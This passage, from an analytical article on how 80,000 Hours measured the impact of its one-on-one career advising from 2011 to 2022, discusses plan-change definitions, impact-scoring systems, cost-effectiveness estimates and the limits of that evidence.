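# 80,000 Hours' evaluations of its one-on-one career advising

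## The advising service and its first evaluations, 2011–2015

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good through their careers. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Student volunteers started it in 2011 within effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The organisation publishes research on careers and advises people one-on-one. In the early years, the most common change among people who took its advice was a move towards "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours described its main effort as helping people work on a safe transition to advanced AI.

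Staff gave informal career advice in 2011 and began formal one-on-one sessions in early 2012. They called this coaching until about 2018 and have called it advising since. 80,000 Hours' *Our strategic review May 2014* (2014) gives the fullest early description of the process. People applied on the website, and staff chose the most altruistic and high-achieving of them. Each person wrote a career plan naming the cause they expected to work on, their likely path and their next steps. An adviser met them to discuss the plan and its biggest uncertainties, then wrote a short report with suggested answers and reading. The adviser introduced them to former advisees where that seemed useful, and met them again to agree on next steps. Finally, the adviser asked for feedback and recorded how the person's plans had changed. A few people got a "case study", in which staff did original research on their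 decision. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our Progress* (2013), a case study took about four days' work in 2013.

The later version is less intensive but has a similar structure. Michelle Hutchinson's *How do you decide who to advise?*, a question-and-answer thread she ran as head of advising, describes a preparation document in which people write down which options they are considering, which roles would suit them and what they are most unsure about. On the call, the adviser might help them rank those options, suggest new ones, point to a specific vacancy or encourage them to apply for a role they feel underqualified for. The adviser often follows up with introductions and reading.

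### Why the effect is hard to measure

An evaluation needs to measure the counterfactual impact of advising, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Hutchinson noted that people fairly often find the preparation document useful by itself. She wrote that when a session ends with a concrete plan, it is very hard to tell whether the person would have made the plan anyway, and that the person probably doesn't know either.

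The effect of advising is also hard to isolate because most people who talk to an adviser have other influences too. 80,000 Hours' *Studies of career change* includes an investment banker in Mexico City who left finance to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that 80,000 Hours was then part of. He had received advising, but he had also read the website and talked to the centre's staff and to people in unrelated networks. The study also includes a mathematics student at MIT who had job offers in software and quantitative trading. An informal conversation with a member of 80,000 Hours persuaded him that his donations would matter more than his direct work, and the advising then confirmed this view. He credited the organisation with about 15% of his total impact.

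That student was already considering both options before anyone advised him, which is typical of applicants. People who apply for career advice are usually close to a decision, so a fair number will change their plans in the following months whatever an adviser does. 80,000 Hours' *Coaching Applications Analysis* (2014) covered 91 applications from October 2013 to January 2014, and 73% of the applicants were in their twenties, when plans often change. Selection makes the effect of advising even harder to measure, because staff picked the most promising applicants, who would probably have done well without help.

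### What counted as a plan change

Until mid-2013, 80,000 Hours knew of individual people who had changed direction but had no systematic record. It then adopted a single measure, the "significant plan change". *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, part of the organisation's annual review of May 2014, defines this by three conditions. The person must say that their confidence in pursuing some mission, cause or next step has moved by 20% or more, and they must attribute the move to 80,000 Hours. There must also be a plausible story about how the organisation caused it, which in practice meant that staff could point to the new information that changed the person's mind.

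The worked example shows that the 20% means percentage points. Someone thinks they have a 55% chance of going to medical school and a 45% chance of going to law school. After reading an article on the 80,000 Hours blog, they change these to 75% and 25%. This 20-point change is the smallest that counts.

The person in this example was probably going to medical school before and probably still is, so a plan change need not involve a different career or any action. The definition also does not require the new plan to be better than the old one. Staff applied the definition more loosely than it was worded, counting any change in someone's first choice as a shift of more than 20%. A person who moved from 55–45 in favour of medicine to 55–45 in favour of law would have counted, despite shifting by only 10 points. Staff gave every change equal weight until the organisation later began to score them.

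### The 107 plan changes

Using this definition, 80,000 Hours counted 107 significant plan changes by the end of 2013. Of these, 58 came from a survey of its users, 20 from a separate evaluation of advising, 19 from an earlier blog post and 10 from what staff already knew. Staff estimated that 14 of the changes happened in 2011, 34 in 2012 and 59 in 2013.

Advising played a part in 46 of these cases, but it did not necessarily cause all 46, because most people had more than one influence and the survey let them tick several. Discussion with people met through the organisation played a part in 45 cases and online reading in 43. For cases from outside the survey, a staff member judged which one, two or three routes had mattered most. In the survey, 37 people named online content as the only significant factor. This is fairly good evidence that the website could change plans without any advising,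 so some of the people who talked to an adviser might have made the same changes just by reading.

80,000 Hours calculated a cost of about £3,500 per plan change. It added the £147,000 it had spent to £233,000 for what its staff, interns and volunteers could have donated if they had been earning to give instead. It valued an hour of staff time at £20 and an hour of an intern's at £7.50. The two sums add up to £380,000, though the document gives the total as £370,000 in one place and £350,000 in another. The discrepancy makes little difference, since all three totals give between £3,270 and £3,550 per change. The figure is the cost of running the whole organisation divided by all the changes it knew of, so it is weak evidence about the cost-effectiveness of advising. For short advising sessions alone, the organisation estimated a cost of about £500 of staff time per plan change.

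80,000 Hours was over 80% confident that a plan change was worth £3,500, and guessed that the changes were worth between one and ten times their cost. One of its arguments assumed that people change jobs about every four years, so a 20-point shift redirects 0.8 years of work, and 107 such shifts redirect about 86 years. The organisation had used the equivalent of 18 years of work, so the changes would pay for themselves if they made the redirected work about 20% more valuable. It conceded that 0.8 years might be too high, because the figure might not properly account for what people would have done anyway. If half of the shifts would have happened regardless, the required improvement doubles to about 40%.

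A second argument relied on donations, which came mostly from a few people. Ten people, sampled at random from the 39 who were earning to give, had donated £200,000 so far and attributed £70,000 of that to 80,000 Hours. One person accounted for 90% of it. Most of the expected value lay in future donations and careers, which nobody could check in 2014. The changes that 80,000 Hours listed as its most impressive included that of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a physics student who expected to give about £100,000 over three years. The entry now has a note about how the organisation changed its advice after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he later founded.

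### The coaching evaluation

The most informative part of the 2014 review is the evaluation that supplied 20 of the 107 cases, because staff recorded people's plans before and after advising them, whereas the survey asked people to remember their earlier views. According to 80,000 Hours, staff completed 18 case studies, and 56% of those people made a significant plan change. Staff also gave 18 people a short session, with a single meeting and no original research, and 39% made such a change. These percentages correspond to ten and seven people. The organisation summarised the result as about 40%, which it said was more than it had expected.

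The sample was smaller than planned. 80,000 Hours' *Review of progress July 2013 to April 2014* gives the original aim as 20 of each kind, and an earlier goal had been 30 case studies by the end of December 2013. Staff finished the 36 by the end of February, after an intern left early and some advisees were slow to respond. With only 18 people in a group, a result of 39% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 20% to 60%. The gap between 39% and 56% could easily be due to chance, and a case study took about 25 hours of research. Short sessions therefore looked like the better use of time, and the organisation decided to do mainly those.

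People advised in the second half of 2013 were fairly satisfied with the service. 80,000 Hours' *How well are our programs performing?* reports that 52% of them rated the service 6 or 7 out of 7 for usefulness, and that all of them said they were more likely than not to recommend it.

But there was no comparison group. Recording plans before and after the sessions avoided relying on people's memory of their earlier plans, but it couldn't show how many would have changed their plans without advice. If a quarter of such applicants would have shifted their plans by 20 points over the same months anyway, the short sessions caused far fewer changes than 39% suggests. Requiring people to credit 80,000 Hours excludes some of these cases, but only those where people recognise that the advice didn't cause the change.

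### The biases and the proposed trial

80,000 Hours itself gave two main reasons to doubt that it had caused the changes. People might underestimate how far other EA groups would have moved them in the same direction, and they might exaggerate the influence of an organisation they supported, especially as about a quarter of them knew the staff personally. The organisation concluded that it had probably overstated its influence. Staff wrote up a random sample of ten changes and asked each person to correct the account. This was a good check on the facts, but it still relied on the people whose judgement of that influence was in doubt.

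The organisation proposed to remedy these problems by handing more of the evaluation to outsiders, collecting better data on new users' plans, and running a randomised controlled trial of advising. It said it would consider the trial once its programmes were more established. In such a trial, staff would choose by lottery which suitable applicants to advise, then compare the later plans and jobs of the two groups to find out what effect the advice had.

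80,000 Hours had enough applicants for a randomised trial of its advising. In the second half of 2013, it received 268 requests and advised 41 people. Even if around half of the applicants would have gained little from the service, as it believed, there were about three suitable people for every place. A trial would have required it to stop picking the best of them. The small number of people it advised was a more serious obstacle. If 39% of advised people changed their plans and 20% would have done so anyway, a trial would need about 85 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The organisation advised about 80 people in the whole of 2013.

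80,000 Hours appears never to have run the trial. A year later it was still measuring the effect of advising with feedback forms. After its 2018 review came out, a reader asked Hutchinson whether the organisation had considered randomised studies with academics, since more people wanted advising than could get it. She replied that she thought such partnerships had been considered to some extent, but she didn't know the details. The closest substitute is a randomised trial that another organisation, Animal Advocacy Careers, ran on its own career calls and reported in *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*.

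### The 2014 cutback

80,000 Hours concluded from the 2014 results that both its website and its advising could change careers, and it decided to put online content first for the rest of the year. The website seemed to have changed about as many plans as advising for a similar investment, and it could reach any number of readers, while an adviser could talk to only one person at a time. Writing for the web also took little extra work beyond the research staff were already doing. Advising would continue mainly as a way to find out which questions people needed answered. The organisation listed reasons this might be a mistake, including that information alone may not be enough to move people and that most of the impact might come from a small number of people who need individual attention.

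The figures for the following year are in 80,000 Hours' *Review of program performance May 2015* (2015).

| | 2013 | 2014 | January–April 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People advised | 78 | 28 | 41 |
| People reporting some change of plan | 29 | 5 | 20 |
| Significant plan changes mainly due to advising | 22 | 3 | 8 |
| Share of people advised | 28% | 11% | 20% |

(The summary of the same review gives 21 for 2013 instead of 22.)

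The drop in the number of people advised accounts for roughly 14 of the 19 lost changes, and the lower rate of plan changes accounts for the other five. At a rate of 28%, the 28 people advised in 2014 would have made about eight changes. 80,000 Hours described the drop in numbers as mainly deliberate, although the staff member in charge of advising was also ill for much of the year and the organisation missed its reduced target of 40 people.

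The organisation attributed the lower rate mainly to spending about three hours on each person in 2014, whereas many people in 2013 had been case studies who received more than 20 hours. This can't fully explain the drop, because by its own account the 2014 process resembled the short sessions of 2013, which had produced plan changes in 39% of cases without any original research. It also gave two other plausible reasons. Staff were slow to reply to people, which the organisation counted as a mistake, and the website had improved so much that applicants had often met the main ideas before they spoke to anyone. If the second reason is right, the rate fell partly because some people needed advising less, rather than because the advising got worse.

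Advising recovered in early 2015, when staff gave it more time. 80,000 Hours put the new rate at over 25%, but its table shows eight changes among 41 people, which is about 20%. The fall and recovery do not isolate the effect of staff time, because several other things changed at once. People now worked through an online tool before a half-hour call or an exchange of emails, they waited less than a week, and two of the most senior staff did most of the advising. The people advised were also different, because anyone willing to pay could have a session, whereas earlier rounds had been competitive.

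The comparison has a deeper problem. Only people who have had advising can credit it with a change of plan, so the count will fall whenever the service shrinks, even if the calls make no difference to anyone's career. A better comparison would need to include what happened to the people the organisation would have advised in 2014 but didn't. Some of them may have changed their plans after reading the website and credited that instead.

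The overall totals don't settle this either. By April 2015 the number of recorded plan changes had risen from 107 to 188, and 80,000 Hours considered its decision vindicated because changes due to online content had risen from about 1.3 a month to 6.5. But responses to its ongoing survey rose from about three a month to about twelve over the same period, largely because it had improved the appeal on its website, so much of the growth could be better record-keeping. 80,000 Hours' *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) attributes 12 of the 81 new changes mainly to advising and 52 to online reading. In it, the organisation warned against concluding that online research was more cost-effective than advising, because it had put several times as much work into the website.

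## Scoring plan changes and hours of advice, 2015–2018

From 2015, 80,000 Hours recorded plan changes much faster than before, with 353 new ones in 2015, up from 74 in 2014. A simple count became a poor guide to their value, because a graduate who chose a slightly better first job counted as much as someone who became a major donor.

The organisation had also dropped the 20-point test it used in 2014. According to 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change*, a change now counted if someone said 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought increased their lifetime impact. Staff left the harder questions to a separate evaluation every year or two: whether the new plans were better, and whether other groups would have caused the changes anyway.

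### From a count to a score

In October 2015 staff began to make these judgements case by case. They gave each plan change a score of 0.1, 1 or 10 for the extra counterfactual impact they expected from it, and called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes" (IASPC). They did this to get a better sense of overall impact, according to 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016). In its review of 2016, 80,000 Hours (2016) added that the ratings made it harder to grow by collecting lots of small changes. The ratings had that effect immediately, as the number of new plan changes grew almost fivefold between 2014 and 2015 while the points rose only from 149 to 327. Of the 601 points recorded by the end of 2015, the organisation attributed 118, about a fifth, to advising.

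One point was meant to be worth about as much as one more person taking the Giving What We Can pledge to give 10% of their income to effective charities (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy, a foundation, gave 80,000 Hours $1.125 million in 2017 after spot-checking some of 80,000 Hours' records. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, was fairly confident that at least half of the points were meaningful and valuable. But the foundation also thought that 80,000 Hours had understated the role of other effective altruism groups, and that many of its biggest successes came from personal networking that would be hard to scale up.

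The scale soon proved too narrow at the top. For 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), staff estimated how much extra money donors would have had to give to do as much good as each of their ten best plan changes. They put the best one at $20 million and the other nine at $1 million to $3 million each. The remaining 90 changes rated 10 averaged about $100,000, so a single category covered a 200-fold range. Staff split that category into 10, 100 and 1,000, and in 2018 they stopped tracking changes rated 0.1.

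| Rating | Typical change in 2015 | Typical change in 2018 | Updated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Building better skills, with no clear focus on the most pressing problems | Not tracked | – |
| 1 | Taking the pledge; earning to give on a medium income | Taking the pledge; changing degree subject; a 10% chance of a rated-10 change | 0.7 |
| 10 | Joining an organisation like the charity evaluator GiveWell; giving over $100,000 a year | A junior job at an EA nonprofit; starting graduate school to work on AI safety | 10 |
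| 100 | – | A promising position in a "priority path", one of the careers 80,000 Hours most wanted people to enter | 150 |
| 1,000 | – | Similar to a rated-100 change, with about ten times the impact | 2,000 |

The last column comes from the appendix to the 2018 review, where 80,000 Hours gave its best guess of the categories' relative value. Between 2017 and 2018, the points recorded fell by 23% with the original weights, from 2,211 to 1,713, and by 33% with the updated weights. But 2017 included the only change rated 1,000 so far, and without that one person's change the total rose by 28% with the original weights and 73% with the updated weights.

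The annual totals are also a poor measure of the work done in a given year, because staff counted points in the year they learned about a change or raised its rating. If they rated someone's plan change 1 in 2014 and 10 in 2015, the 2015 total went up by nine, even if they had advised that person in 2013.

In 2018 staff began to record negative plan changes, where they thought they had made someone's career less valuable. They found five, compared with more than 2,100 positive ones. Four were rated −1 and one was rated −10. 80,000 Hours thought there were probably more and added a question about harm to its user survey. The survey was unlikely to reach many of the people affected, since people who regret taking 80,000 Hours' advice have little reason to stay in touch with it.

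### Sharing the credit

The ratings were supposed to measure counterfactual impact, but when several groups help the same person, their combined credit can be more or less than the value of the plan change. 80,000 Hours gave the example of Sally, who makes a plan change worth 50 units of value after Group A spends 49 hours helping her and Group B spends one. If she needed both groups, each can claim all 50 units, because the change would not have happened without its help, and together they claim 100. If either group's help would have been enough, neither gets any credit, because she would have changed her plans with only the other's help.

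Real cases often resemble the version where both groups are necessary. In the main text of the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described Cassidy, a doctor who found its page on medical careers while searching online for ways to have more impact. She moved into public health and went to local EA events. Two advisers then helped her think through her options and introduced her to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. She went on to work there on biological risks. She and 80,000 Hours' staff thought she was unlikely to have ended up there without its help. The organisers of the local events and the people at the institute might reasonably have said the same about their own help.

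Staff reduced their ratings to account for the chance that a change would have happened anyway, either at the same time or later. The reduction could range from below 20% to above 80%. This method did not divide credit among groups when a change required help from all of them. 80,000 Hours knew this but kept the method because every alternative it had considered also had serious drawbacks. It replaced the points system in 2019.

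### Workshops and the return to advising

In December 2015 staff created a four-hour workshop based on the same ideas as the website's career guide. In 2016 they gave 48 workshops to more than 2,000 people, mostly at leading universities. 80,000 Hours found that about 10% of attendees made a plan change right away, so a workshop for 30 people produced about three. It estimated that producing three changes through one-on-one advice would take about 24 hours. Staff thought one reason for the difference was that workshops reached people early in their decisions, whereas people who applied for advising usually had specific plans already. They decided not to expand advising, except perhaps for very promising people who had read the guide.

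80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* (2016) states that the team "didn't do much coaching" that year, but staff probably still advised at least 80 people. The number almost tripled in 2017, when staff advised 278 people between June and December alone. The maximum for 2016 is about 200, because staff advised 267 people in 2014–2016, including 28 in 2014 and at least 41 in 2015. Advising took little staff time in 2016, although it reached more people than in 2014. All in-person work, including the workshops, took up 22% of the team's time that year. Advising took 596 hours over the three years, while a full-time adviser has about 900 hours a year for it.

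The comparison with workshops counted only the changes that people reported straight away, and such an early count can leave out a lot. Three changes in 24 hours is about 0.13 per hour, but by the end of 2018 the organisation estimated that its advising in 2014–2016 had produced about one point per hour. Workshop attendees may also have gone on to make bigger changes, so the later estimate doesn't show that the workshops were a mistake.

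80,000 Hours reversed the decision in February 2017. It had found that it could attract very promising people by inviting readers of its specialist pages to apply for advice. It reported that advising these people produced more points per hour than the workshops and many more changes rated 10. It stopped giving workshops and put two full-time staff on advising. The number of new changes rated 10 rose from 19 in 2016 to 50 in 2017.

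Much of the improvement came from choosing different people. Staff now gave priority to "tier 1" applicants, roughly the top fifth by their chance of entering a priority path, their focus on social impact and how much advice could help them. A typical tier 1 applicant had a quantitative degree from a leading university and wanted to enter AI safety. In September 2017, 225 people applied, and staff put 43 in tier 1 and advised 41 people. Choosing applicants this way should raise points per hour, but it worsens the existing problem that the most promising applicants may do well without help.

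### The 2018 waitlist

Demand exceeded advising capacity in late 2017, when new applicants faced a wait of more than six weeks. 80,000 Hours closed applications for most of 2018 and opened a waitlist, which more than 3,800 people joined. It also unexpectedly lost an adviser for over six months, and estimated that it lost 100 to 300 points as a result. Staff advised 217 people that year (the appendix gives several slightly different figures, from 211 to 223).

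The waitlist yielded fewer tier 1 applicants, the people 80,000 Hours most wanted to advise, than the organisation expected. It had estimated that about 10% of the people on the list were tier 1, but when staff invited 2,098 of them to apply, only 23% did, and staff placed 16% of those applications in tier 1. That is about 77 people, or under 4% of those invited. At that rate, the whole list would supply about 140 tier 1 applicants, fewer than half of the 300 that one full-time adviser could see in a year. However, about a third of the organisation's tier 1 applicants came through referrals and similar routes, and it had not advertised advising to the 210,000 people on its newsletter.

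The number of new changes rated 10 fell from 50 to 38 in 2018, which could mean that advising had become less effective. But 80,000 Hours thought it had applied a stricter standard that year and might have undercounted these changes by about 20%. Correcting for this would bring the figure to about 47, so the stricter standard could explain most of the fall. New changes rated 100 rose from two to ten, but these mostly reflected work from earlier years.

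### Points per hour of advising

80,000 Hours measured the efficiency of its advising by dividing the points from each group of advisees by the hours staff spent on that group, including selection, preparation and follow-up.

| People advised in | 2014–2016 | June–December 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 267 | 278 | 219 |
| Hours | 596 | 889 | 560 |
| Rated-100 changes | 4 | 4 | 1 |
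| Points, original weights | 570 | 646 | 187 |
| Points, rated-100 changes worth 150 | 770 | 846 | 237 |
| Points per hour, original weights | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Points per hour, updated weights | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The rate appears to fall by more than two-thirds. The organisation's main explanation was that high ratings take years to appear. A rating of 100 came an average of 1.2 years after the advice, and could take more than three. This explanation is convincing for 2018, because staff had advised many of those people only months before. The average probably understates the delay, since it leaves out everyone who had not yet reached that rating. A fair comparison requires assessing each group after the same length of time. Staff had been able to do this only since summer 2017, and they saw no clear trend.

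The figure for 2014–2016 is also much less certain than it looks, because staff estimated the points for that period instead of adding them up. They took the four changes rated 100, worth 400 points, and assumed that these made up 70% of the total, as such changes had in the past. This gives about 570 points, and raising the weight of the four changes to 150 adds another 200. With only three such changes, the same method gives about 430 points, or 580 after reweighting. The rate then falls from 1.3 to 0.97 points per hour, almost the same as in 2017, so one person's plan change accounts for nearly all of the apparent decline between the first two periods.

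All of these rates include plan changes that advising only partly caused, as well as those that staff merely discovered through advising. 80,000 Hours suggested dividing the figures by 2 or 3 to separate the contribution of advising from that of its other work. The rate for 2014–2016 would then be about 0.4 to 0.65 points per hour.

The organisation also asked people what had most influenced their plan changes. Among 13 people with rated-100 changes in 2017 and 2018, five named advising, four named talking to someone in the community and two named online research. Among 39 people with rated-10 changes in 2018, 12 named advising and 21 named online research. About a third of each group therefore named advising, though with only 13 answers, the true share for rated-100 changes could be from about 15% to 70%. Like the earlier surveys, these answers don't show how many people would have changed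 their plans anyway.

80,000 Hours was also trying headhunting, or finding candidates for specific vacancies. It estimated that headhunting produced 0.55 points per hour in the second half of 2018 and 0.5 in earlier trials, slightly more than the 0.4 for advising in 2018. But about five months of headhunting had produced only one or two plan changes, and staff found it hard to separate its effect from that of ordinary advising. The figures are too weak to show which was the better use of time.

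### The value of one more adviser

In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours proposed growing the team from about 13 to 25 people over three years, including up to ten advisers or headhunters. To support this, it estimated that one more adviser would have 900 hours a year for advising, enough for 300 tier 1 applicants at three hours each. At 1.9 points per hour, this would eventually produce 1,710 points. Staff lowered their central guess to about 1,000, with a range of 300 to 3,000, partly because they doubted that past results would continue at the same rate. The cost would be about $350,000, or $350 per point at the central guess.

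The 1.9 does not match the organisation's own table, which gives 1.3 for the same years and the same weights. The difference is large enough to matter:

| Points per hour | Points from 900 hours | Divided by 2 | Divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, as in the projection | 1,710 | 855 | 570 |
| 1.3, as in the table | 1,170 | 585 | 390 |
| 0.97, with three rated-100 changes | 873 | 437 | 291 |

The central guess of 1,000 is reasonable if the adviser and the rest of 80,000 Hours share the credit. For advising alone, the table's rate suggests about 400 to 600 points.

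However, comparing those lower figures with the full $350,000 would be too harsh, because that sum appears to cover 2.2 years of staff work plus some management, including a colleague to attract applicants through the website and research. The organisation put the cost of a typical new employee at about $120,000. At that cost, 390 to 585 points would cost about $205 to $310 each, compared with about $300 each for 1,170 points at the full $350,000.

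Even the lowest figure in the table would justify the expense if the values 80,000 Hours reported for plan changes are right. The 291 points equal about two rated-100 changes at 150 points each, and each change would cost $175,000 at the full price. 80,000 Hours reported that donors and researchers typically valued such a change at $1 million to $3 million. But it had asked them what it would be worth for someone to enter one of these roles several years sooner, and their answers could not show whether advising had made anyone move that much earlier.

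## New measures and many more calls, 2019–2022

After the 2018 review came out, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), contacted some of the people who had made its most valuable plan changes. She asked them in detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some gave it much less credit than the review had. She estimated that the organisation's effect on the changes it tracked was half what the review had claimed. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes this overstatement as the most important mistake the organisation found out about in 2019. If the error applied equally to advising, the projected cost of a point from one more adviser would rise from $350 to $700. Her estimate still depends on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done, so the true error could be larger or smaller.

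Staff then reviewed their records and concluded that they had been too optimistic about how easy it is to cause a "trajectory change", meaning a lasting change in the direction of someone's career that would not have happened otherwise. This was especially true for people with existing ties to effective altruism, since others in the movement often help them change careers anyway. Five changes that staff had rated 100 or more did not meet the new standard.

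80,000 Hours had also overvalued "speed-ups", where someone makes the same move sooner. Suppose advice leads a consultant to start work on pandemic preparedness in 2019 instead of 2021. The gain is less than two years of work, because by 2021 the consultant would have had more skills and contacts and been better at the new job from the start. The 2018 figures did not properly account for this. 80,000 Hours also found that its treatment of opportunity costs had probably made its work look more cost-effective than it was, and that staff had rated similar changes inconsistently. Many donors had not found the points useful, and the points had often not helped staff set priorities.

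### DIPYs and criteria-based plan changes

80,000 Hours spent about a year of one person's time in 2019 on two replacements for IASPC. It introduced them in its 2019 review, which it didn't publish until it had heard from some of its largest donors (80,000 Hours, 2020). Staff did detailed case studies of the "top plan changes", which account for most of the expected value, and estimated the results in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs). They also counted criteria-based plan changes (CBPCs) among a wider range of people.

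One DIPY is roughly the value, discounted for time, that a promising person produces in one year during the most productive decades of their career, according to a definition that a reader, EdoArad, quoted in a comment on Todd's *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review* (2021). "Promising" here means someone who takes an effective altruist approach and is, for example, a postdoc working on a top problem at one of the world's top 30 universities, or a machine-learning PhD student at a top-three university who aims to work on AI safety or policy.

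The case studies are private, but an invented one shows how the unit works. Suppose a researcher of that standard has 20 peak years ahead and, without advice, would have had a 20% chance of spending them on something of little value. Before discounting, the advice is worth about four DIPYs. If it only made the researcher start a year earlier, it is worth at most one.

80,000 Hours estimated that advising produced 3.8 DIPYs a year per full-time staff member in 2018–2019, though it called the figures "not robust". According to EdoArad, advising took 2.5 to 3 full-time staff in the years after 2016, and they made about 250 calls a year in total. That works out to 9.5 to 11.4 DIPYs a year, or one for every 22 to 26 calls. EdoArad argued that advising should count as a success if it produced more than one DIPY a year per staff member, assuming each could produce about one a year in other work.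 Advising would pass this test even if the new measure overstated its effect twofold, as the old one had.

The estimate for 2016 is 41.5 DIPYs per full-time member of staff, about 11 times as high. Advising took only 0.2 of a full-time job that year, so the total was 8.3 DIPYs from about 100 calls. That is one DIPY for every 12 calls, about twice the later rate, so most of the gap comes from how little staff time the organisation recorded for 2016. Two careers like the invented one would account for nearly all of the 8.3 DIPYs.

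A CBPC is simpler. The 2022 user survey counted one when a person reported taking a different job or graduate course and put the chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours at 30% or more. This is stricter than the 2014 definition in that a change of intention no longer counts, but lenient in that the person may think it up to 70% likely that they would have made the change anyway. 80,000 Hours expected CBPCs to be quicker to rate than IASPC, more consistent between raters and easier for donors to understand, but was unsure how closely they tracked the top plan changes.

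Brenton Mayer, who ran the organisation's impact evaluation until late 2022, described the DIPY's defects in comments on 80,000 Hours' two-year review (2023). It was the closest he had come to a single figure that a charity could rely on the way a company relies on revenue, but he did not think it was good enough for that. The results arrive years late and take hundreds of hours to produce. Raters often disagree with each other, and even with their own earlier scores. Most estimates come from case studies that outsiders can't check, in which 80,000 Hours' own staff question people, who may give the answers they think the staff want. He added that the DIPY captures only a small fraction of the organisation's impact and leaves out its side effects.

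He therefore weighed the case studies alongside 80,000 Hours' user survey, its data on how people used its services, and people's impressions of the quality of its published work. He also used two outside surveys, the EA Survey and one that Open Philanthropy ran on what had led people into longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future. The outside surveys help with one of his objections, because respondents were not talking to 80,000 Hours, but respondents still had to judge what had influenced them.

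Better interviews wouldn't solve a further problem. An outside researcher pointed out to 80,000 Hours' Arden Koehler that a DIPY estimate depends above all on how much good someone thinks each kind of work does. A donor who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous might value a career in AI safety at zero, and one who thinks such careers speed up dangerous technology might value it below zero. Koehler had written that the DIPY estimates were very rough and that the organisation did not put much weight on them.

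### The November 2020 review

In the year to November 2020, 80,000 Hours added 12 top plan changes to its records and removed one that no longer met its criteria. It also recorded 188 CBPCs. These counts cover the whole organisation, not just advising. According to the review, the advising team missed its target for the number of calls.

Benjamin Todd, then chief executive, lowered his estimate of plan changes per member of staff in 2018–2019 by 20% and raised his estimate for 2016–2017. He thought the organisation had caused fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. His leading explanation was that its audience had grown greatly between 2015 and 2017, which gave it a one-off chance to reach people who were ready to change careers.

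The review gave other possible reasons, some of them specific to advising. Peter McIntyre, who did most of the advising in 2017, might have been unusually good at it. Advisers had also encouraged people more forcefully to work on AI safety that year, which might have produced more plan changes but probably pushed some people too hard. The apparent peak could also be partly an error in the estimates. The explanation matters because a better adviser's methods might be teachable, but the gains from reaching a new audience can't be repeated with the same people. The annual totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they all apply to the same year.

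In April 2019 staff removed the newsletter sign-up from the website's homepage, which cut new subscriptions by about 40% until they restored it in November. Subscribers are much more likely to fill in the impact survey, so some people who changed careers in this period may never have told 80,000 Hours. The organisation thought the removal might have made its evaluation less reliable.

Staff also looked at how advising had helped the people who made recent plan changes. Introductions to people and jobs were most valuable, followed by encouragement and then basic checks on their plans. None of these requires the days of research that went into a case study in 2013. Advisers could therefore plausibly see many more people without giving each of them worse help, although introductions depend on whom the advisers know.

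### The headhunting pause and the expansion

80,000 Hours merged its advising and headhunting teams in 2020 because their work had begun to overlap, and it paused headhunting in January 2021. According to 80,000 Hours, early data suggested that headhunting was less cost-effective than advising, and the organisation had too many programmes for its size. Its estimate for headhunting in 2018–2019 was 2.5 DIPYs per member of staff, a third less than for advising, whereas the 2018 review had put headhunting slightly ahead. This difference is weak evidence, because headhunting had begun only in 2018 and both figures are "not robust". The shortage of staff was a better reason to stop, since the organisation had only about 15 staff for five programmes.

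The merged team put its time into advising, and the service grew quickly:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 |
| Calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 38 | 25 |
| Average usefulness rating (out of 7) | 5.91 | 5.98 | 5.88 |

More advisers made the increase possible. 80,000 Hours hired two in 2021, Alex Lawsen and Matt Reardon, and reported at the end of the year that it had more people focused on advising than ever before. Applications rose even faster than calls, especially in 2022, when the organisation's marketing budget grew from about $120,000 to $2.65 million. Only about 7% of that budget was spent directly on promoting the one-on-one service, but the rest brought many new readers to the website, where some would have seen the invitation to apply.

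The two-year review by 80,000 Hours reported that the one-on-one team made three times as many calls in 2022 as in 2020, but the later figures in the table show a fivefold rise. The most likely explanation is that the earlier count for 2020 included headhunting calls, which the same team was still making that year. About 190 such calls would account for the difference. But this is a guess, because 80,000 Hours has confirmed only that it changed how it tracked some of its figures.

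The usefulness ratings barely changed, which is fairly good evidence that the calls did not become noticeably worse for the people who had them. The ratings don't show whether those people were as likely to enter a priority career as the smaller group advised in 2020. One reason for doubt is that the staff member in charge of marketing thought people who found 80,000 Hours through marketing were, on average, less interested in its advice. But advisers could choose from many more applicants in 2022, and they made fewer calls per 100 applications.

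If each call had stayed as valuable as in 2018–2019, the 1,423 calls in 2022 would have produced about 55 to 65 DIPYs, but nobody has checked whether they did. As of March 2023, 80,000 Hours had not repeated the case studies since 2020, so its last full estimate of advising's value predated nearly all of the growth. Staff had made what Mayer called a "scrappy" internal update to the analysis, but they hadn't agreed on figures to publish. The organisation believed its impact per staff member had fallen as it grew, though it didn't know by how much, and still thought the expansion worthwhile.

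Mayer's reasons for not redoing the analysis were practical. Donors and potential staff gave such estimates little weight, or preferred to study the underlying material and reach their own conclusions. Combining 2021 and 2022 into a single review saved hundreds of hours of staff time. The reviews also became much shorter, from 109 pages in 2019 to 42 in 2020 and 14 for 2021–2022, not counting appendices. These changes were understandable for a small organisation, but they left outsiders with less evidence about advising as the service grew much larger. Much of the remaining data was also private because, as 80,000 Hours later explained, it contained personal details or came from other people's unpublished analyses.

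### The 2022 user survey

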